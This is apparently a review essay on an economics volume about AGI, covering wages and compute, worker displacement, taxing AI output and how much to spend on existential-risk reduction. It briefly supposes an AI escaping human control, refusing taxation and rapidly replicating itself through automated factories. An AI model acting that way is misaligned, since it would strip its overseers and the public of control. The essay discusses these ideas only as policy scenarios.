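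His figure for present capacity rests on a 2023 estimate and is now too low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that chips equal to about 16 million of Nvidia's H100s were running at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at the low, 8-bit precision that Epoch AI uses for the comparison, which gives a total of about 3 × 10^22 operations per second. By July 2026 the total may have been nearer 9 × 10^22. This figure is based on *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026), which reports that the largest sites have computing power equal to 12 million H100s and make up 27 percent of the world total, although some of those sites were still under construction. Even with this larger figure, the limit is still above 99.99 percent.

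Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total AI computing power kept growing at that rate, it would match that of all human brains combined in about 12 years and reach 10^30 flops in about 18. Reaching 10^30 flops would require far more energy-efficient chips, because enough H100s, at roughly 700 watts each, would use about twice the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

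The limit could also take effect much sooner. If a brain performs 10^16 flops, the limit falls below 1 percent when total computing power reaches 10^28 flops. Brains may also be the wrong measure, since wages are capped by the compute AI needs to do the job, which could be far less than a brain uses. Lichtenberg's article gives 10^18 flops as the power of all human brains combined, but Restrepo uses that figure for one brain. If Lichtenberg's version were correct, existing computers would already have a thousand times the computing power of all human brains.

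### Smooth and jagged transitions

How the economy reaches this end point depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. If the algorithms exist but compute is scarce, firms automate work only when they have enough compute to make automation profitable, starting with the tasks that need the least compute. Workers move gradually to other tasks. Wages for a particular skill may fall temporarily, but total wages rise throughout.

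If compute is plentiful and algorithms are missing, each new algorithm takes effect as soon as it is discovered. Suppose that in the bread and wine economy, machines can bake but nobody knows how to automate winemaking. With 100 units of compute, the ten winemakers are scarce and earn 1.58 each. When someone discovers how to automate winemaking, output rises from 31.6 to 35 and the wage immediately drops to 1. Had the method existed from the start, machines would have begun making wine once compute reached 40 units. Wages would have climbed slowly to 1 by then and stayed there. Workers end up earning 1 in both cases, but in the first they may have taken out mortgages based on a wage of 1.58.

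Restrepo thinks demand from the most valuable uses could keep the transition smooth. His main example is science, which should get priority early on because its results make all later compute more productive. Chips used for research can't replace office workers at the same time. But Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of the chapter, expect compute to limit some tasks and algorithms to limit others.

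### Growth when machines do the science

When machines do the research as well, Restrepo finds that output grows at a long-run rate of

g_Y = g_Q(1 + 1/β),

where g_Q is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 20 percent a year, the extra compute adds 20 points to growth and better technology adds another 10, for a total of 30 percent. In older models of this kind, the number of researchers limits technology, so growth in the end depends on population. Here it can continue while the population shrinks.

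In Restrepo's model, growth of thirty percent a year is extremely fast but steady, because compute grows at a rate set outside the model. A richer economy with better technology does not build chips any faster. In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy invests part of its output in new capital, so more capital leads to more research, more output and then still more capital. Once machines can do enough of the work, output approaches infinity in finite time, and wages rise with it. Output in Restrepo's model would also approach infinity if the economy spent a fixed share of its output on compute. His result is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth, since his assumption about compute rules it out. Korinek and Suh think fixed inputs would probably keep output from becoming infinite, but they have no model that combines fixed inputs with the feedback from investment.

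Seth Benzell, Fradkin's co-host on the podcast where they discussed the paper, finds steady growth reassuring. He thinks power is tied to GDP, which grows fast but not overnight in such models, so he doubts that an AI's power could explode overnight. Fradkin replies that this argument doesn't rule out an AI starting an automated factory and tripling itself within a week.

### Whether workers would be better off

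Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot lower total wages below their pre-AGI level. Suppose a small group with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce moved to a "no-AGI zone". The group would produce as much as it did before AGI, and the rest of the economy would lose what the group had been adding, which in a competitive market equals the group's wages. If those wages were lower than the old ones, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the wages must be at least as high as before AGI.

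Restrepo uses "before" to mean an economy with no compute and no automation. Thompson and colleagues object that this leaves open whether workers gain by going from today's partial automation to full automation, and they cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job. The winemakers' pay, for example, falls from 1.58 to 1, which is still double what they earned with no machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage under full automation equals the wage under none, so Restrepo's theorem holds, but workers still lose 64 percent of their starting pay. Lichtenberg's article reports Restrepo's guarantee without giving the baseline.

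Thompson and colleagues also doubt that labor and compute are the only scarce inputs, since rare earth minerals could limit growth whatever AI can do. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if the no-AGI zone has to compete with machines for land or energy. He argues that wages and income from land and similar inputs would still rise combined, and that people own those inputs as they own their labor. But a rise in the combined total would not necessarily help workers who rent. Benzell worries that, because AI would offer a better return, investors would stop paying for the tools and training that make people productive.

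Another objection concerns constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling all compute and labor doubles output. Restrepo's formula links work to consumers' satisfaction, and tastes change as people get richer. They spend more on healthcare, entertainment and education, and some want fulfilling work for its own sake. Some things may also have to come from a person. Thompson and colleagues mention athletes, and Benzell mentions a Jewish ceremony in which parents of a firstborn son must pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Restrepo replies in the slides that human performers would have to compete with AI entertainment, and that even if people treasured an art infinitely, only a select few would earn rising wages from it.

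Thompson and colleagues doubt the premise about compute as well. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, and although AI chips have improved for longer, they face the same physical limits. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, and more efficient hardware as much as a 45-fold increase, but algorithms have theoretical limits too. Without gains from either, more computing power costs proportionately more money. You's sales figures show that the supply of compute is still growing fast, but not how much of that growth comes from better chips rather than higher spending. If compute stopped growing too early, firms would never find it worthwhile to automate some bottleneck work, and the people doing it would stay scarce. Thompson and colleagues therefore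 want economists to model the supply of compute in future work instead of assuming it.

### Meaning without work

Restrepo's title refers to another loss, that of being needed. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI nobody would miss them. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Stevenson asks whether people could live well without being needed. Higher incomes would probably make them more satisfied, since life satisfaction rises with income in every country, though each extra dollar adds less. But in a survey of 132 countries, people in poorer ones were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose, a pattern that disappears after adjusting for religiosity. In Japan, *ikigai*, or what makes life worth living, is associated much more with volunteering and community life than with income. Stevenson's closest precedent is the housewife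 of the 1950s and 1960s, whose appliances at first led to higher standards of cleanliness instead of free time, and then left many women wondering what the effort was for. It took new roles, including paid jobs, to restore a sense of purpose. Stevenson fears that most people will wait decades for their share of the gains, as British workers did between 1760 and 1840, and that new sources of purpose and status will be slow to appear. Marinescu adds in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* that losing a job raises a person's risk of dying, and that governments would find it easier to replace the paycheck than whatever else the job provided.

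## Displaced workers, tax revenue and spending on AI safety

Even if total wages never fell below their pre-AGI level, as Restrepo argues, some workers could lose a great deal, and so could governments that rely on wage taxes. Four chapters of the volume try to estimate or model these and other potential losses, including human extinction.

### Who could cope with losing a job

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scores 356 occupations, which employ 95.9 percent of the US workforce, on exposure to AI and adaptive capacity. Exposure is roughly the share of an occupation's tasks in which language models of the GPT-4 generation could double a worker's productivity. Adaptive capacity is the ability to move from a lost job to new work without heavy losses. It gives equal weight to four measures: the typical worker's savings (excluding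 homes, cars and businesses), the similarity of the occupation's skills to those of other large or growing occupations, the density of jobs where its workers live, and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Exposure and adaptive capacity are positively correlated (0.502). Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million have above-median capacity, but another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for capacity. In the volume's introduction, Agrawal and colleagues give a figure of 7.2 million for this last group, probably because they were working from an earlier draft.

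Most of the 6.1 million do clerical and administrative work. The 1.7 million ordinary secretaries and administrative assistants have an exposure of 59 percent and a capacity score of 14 out of 100. Marketing managers have almost the same exposure, 60 percent, but a capacity score of 100. The vulnerable group's share of workers is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks.

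Much of the correlation between the index and exposure arises because well-paid office workers have savings. Based on the correlations that Manning and Aguirre report between the components, an index without savings would have a correlation with exposure of only about 0.3. Savings help workers pay the rent during a long job search, but Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that there is little evidence they lead to better-paid jobs afterwards.

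In *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, Papanikolaou (2025) objects that exposure is a poor guide to who loses work. Automatic switching did everything telephone operators did, and their jobs disappeared. Software that only files an economist's expense reports leaves more time for economics, and might even increase the demand for economists. But when Papanikolaou and three colleagues studied American workers' earnings from 1980 to 2010, they found that technologies that raised demand for an occupation still modestly lowered the earnings of people already in it, while newcomers earned more. Older workers and those with high pay for their occupation lost the most, which an average score for the occupation doesn't show.

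The index is even less informative about AI that can do all work. Transferable skills are valuable because other occupations need them, and Manning and Aguirre weight those occupations by official employment projections to 2034. They note that transformative AI could make entire skills redundant across many occupations at once, leaving workers who look adaptable today with no other occupation to move to. Even before that, displaced clerks might crowd into child care, which has little exposure to AI, and make jobs there less secure. Savings would still help workers until they ran out.

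### Countries that import their AI

Savings also run out faster when prices are high. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that buys all its AI from abroad. Firms that adopt AI cut their costs and lay off workers, who crowd into other jobs and push down wages there. If AI were cheap, consumers would at least get lower prices. A monopolist can charge for each use of its AI, which keeps prices up, and charge for access, which keeps new firms out and reduces choice. The fees go abroad, so the country can end up poorer even though its firms have become more productive. Displaced workers' real wages fall when cheap AI arrives and again when the monopolist raises its price, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". The second fall happens because a firm that has fully automated a job may not rehire anyone after a moderate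 price rise, although more expensive machines normally make people more attractive to hire. Its former workers then pay more for goods without earning more. Capping one fee doesn't solve the problem, because the monopolist raises the other. The argument depends on AI profits leaving the country, though Athey and Scott Morton think it also roughly fits a country whose own AI companies' profits reach few of its people.

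### Taxing consumption, then AI

Governments would have more displaced workers to support just as their main source of revenue shrank. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labor could raise, as a share of output:

labor share / (1 + ε × labor share),

where ε measures how strongly people cut back their work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, a plausible value, and labor gets 60 percent of income, the maximum is 46 percent of output. If labor's share fell to 29 percent, the maximum would be about 25 percent, which is what all American taxes together bring in now, and reaching it would take a tax rate of 87 percent. As the labor share approaches zero, so does the revenue.

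In the first of Korinek and Lockwood's two stages, labor loses its importance but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so governments can tax consumption. A permanent 25 percent tax on purchases works like a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth, because every dollar, whether newly earned or already saved, buys a fifth less. Unlike a tax on investment income, it doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. A consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to replace all current US taxes.

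People can evade such a tax, or avoid it by doing things themselves, for example washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Among the popular proposals for taxing AI, a tax on the AI services that households buy is a consumption tax and suits the first stage. A tax on the computers or robots that firms use would discourage investment, so Korinek and Lockwood mostly leave it for later.

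The second stage becomes necessary because a consumption tax only reaches what people spend. If a few people owned the AI industry, already had everything they wanted and reinvested their remaining income, or if AI systems decided for themselves what to build, most output would go into more machines. The government would then have little to tax in wages or consumer spending. Korinek and Lockwood model the extreme case, in which a single AI entity owns all the capital. Each year it uses some of its resources for its own purposes, the government takes a share of what remains, and people live on that share. The government has to decide how much to take now and how much to leave to grow.

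The best tax rate in this model is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's. With the common value of 0.96 for β, the rate is 4 percent. The tax applies to the capital itself as well as to what the capital produces, so it is much heavier than a 4 percent tax on profits. More patient societies should tax less and let the capital grow.

In the volume's introduction, Agrawal and colleagues take the lesson to be that the best tax rate depends on human patience and not on AI's productivity. That is true only for logarithmic utility, a convenient assumption about how much people value extra consumption. In a footnote, Korinek and Lockwood consider what they think is a more realistic case, in which people are less willing to accept a low living standard now for a higher one later. If untaxed capital would grow by 20 percent a year, the best rate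 is then about 11 percent. At that rate, people can initially consume 2.6 times as much as they could at 4 percent, but their consumption grows by 7 percent a year instead of 15, and after about 14 years they have less to consume.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) finds both taxes less novel than Korinek and Lockwood do. Most rich countries already have value-added taxes, and most already tax dividends and corporate profits. Economists usually advise against taxing the normal return on investment, but Weinzierl thinks governments do it partly to make the economic system seem legitimate, which would matter even more if AI's owners became enormously rich.

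Weinzierl sees displaced workers as the harder problem, and would rather subsidize work than pay everyone a basic income. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, which found that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits, such as social contact or political stability, that people don't take into account when deciding whether to work. The health and social costs of unemployment that Marinescu describes suggest that work may have such benefits.

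Weinzierl's most serious objection is to the second stage. He doubts that an AI that had slipped out of human control would let anyone tax it, and suspects that taxation in such a world "will not really be meaningful". The model doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that the AI entity pays. The objection has less force if AI belongs to a few satisfied billionaires, because then the government only has to be stronger than they are. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss having governments or ordinary citizens buy shares in AI companies early on, which would give people a claim on AI's output before the second stage arrives and might delay that stage.

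### What safety is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) tries to put a price on dangers such as AI that nobody can control and people using AI to do harm, for example by designing a virus far deadlier than smallpox. Jones begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP by cutting back on economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. The comparison is only suggestive, since the pandemic was short and, as Jones concedes, there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

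US regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the yearly US GDP per person of $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that comes to between 5 and 6 percent of GDP a year. People should be willing to pay this much to remove the whole risk, but safety spending may remove only a little of it.

Jones's March 2025 draft deals with this through a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. Spending on safety lowers a one-time risk of extinction, and everyone who survives gets to enjoy the rest of their life. Spending is at its best level when another dollar would do as much good in either use. Jones writes this first-order condition as

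s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is in years of consumption: $10 million divided by the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000 is about 180. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1 percent for the risk, the result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent. Jones treats this as a rough lower bound on the share of GDP worth spending.

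The full model gives much larger numbers. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent and comes after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. People discount the future by 1 percent a year and give no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

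| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can eliminate at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% | 0.56% |

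The draft's abstract refers to risks over "the next decade", while the published abstract refers to "the next decade or two". Using a two-decade horizon lowers the yearly figure by about a third.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs. In 33.1 percent of the runs, it was zero because even the first dollar did more good as consumption. Optimal spending in the baseline case also falls to zero if the risk is only 0.1 percent, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

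Jones's baseline is hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. Under its assumptions, spending a full year's GDP ($85,000 per person) would lower the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy appears to come from mismatched units in the draft, which measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, making safety look ten times as valuable as it should.

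With matching units, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, and a risk of 10 percent, rather than 1 percent, would be needed to justify spending 15.8 percent of GDP. The rough lower bound becomes 1.8 percent of a single year's GDP, or 0.18 percent a year for ten years. The simulation average would shrink too. The published chapter seems to keep the 15.8 percent baseline, since Agrawal and colleagues give it as around 16 percent.

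After this correction, Jones's claim that a 1 percent risk justifies high spending even for people who care only about themselves no longer holds. High spending can still be justified if the risk is greater or if people have some concern for those not yet born. A 5 percent risk within ten years would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At a 1 percent risk, concern for one future generation would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP.

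GDP, consumption and Covid deaths are measured, and the $10 million figure is an established estimate, although it comes from much smaller risks. The other important inputs are assumptions: the size of the risk, when it comes, how much of it spending could remove and how fast. The ranges in the simulations are also assumptions, so averaging over 10 million runs does not make the answer better supported.

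It is also unclear how far actual spending falls short. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the gap at more than three orders of magnitude, or over a thousandfold. If the target were 1 percent of US GDP, about $290 billion a year, a gap that size would mean actual spending was below $290 million a year. The post argues for more funding, so its estimate is a loose indication at best. One commenter doubts that money is the main constraint, because many people who work on the risk accuse each other of having made it worse. In Jones's model, by contrast, spending never increases the risk.

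In *Existential AI risk*, the workshop's comment on the paper, Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk but doubts that governments value preventing extinction as highly as Jones does. Chevalier tests this with US spending on asteroid deflection, which has totaled at most about $3 billion, including a successful trial in 2022. If that spending halved the danger for ten years, the country paid about $0.75 million for each American life it could expect to save, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. At that value, the best amount to spend in Jones's baseline is zero, even without correcting the units.

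Chevalier's estimate counts an asteroid that hits one American city as if it killed the whole population. Leaving out such asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still very low. The public doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since 60 percent of Americans surveyed in 2023 wanted asteroid defense to be a top priority for NASA. Chevalier suggests that voters may find it hard to judge whether spending on such unlikely events is adequate, and that spending on AI risk is even harder to judge because nobody agrees on the odds. The 2026 US budgets maintained spending on asteroids but cut spending on AI risk.

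Spending is also low because a country that protects the world pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. Hardly anyone outside the United States and Europe pays for asteroid defense, for example. Jones's model doesn't include this problem because it has a single decision-maker. Chevalier thinks that with AI, other countries could do something worse than free-ride. If the United States accepted costly limits on its own AI development, countries with more to gain from fast growth might respond by taking greater risks.
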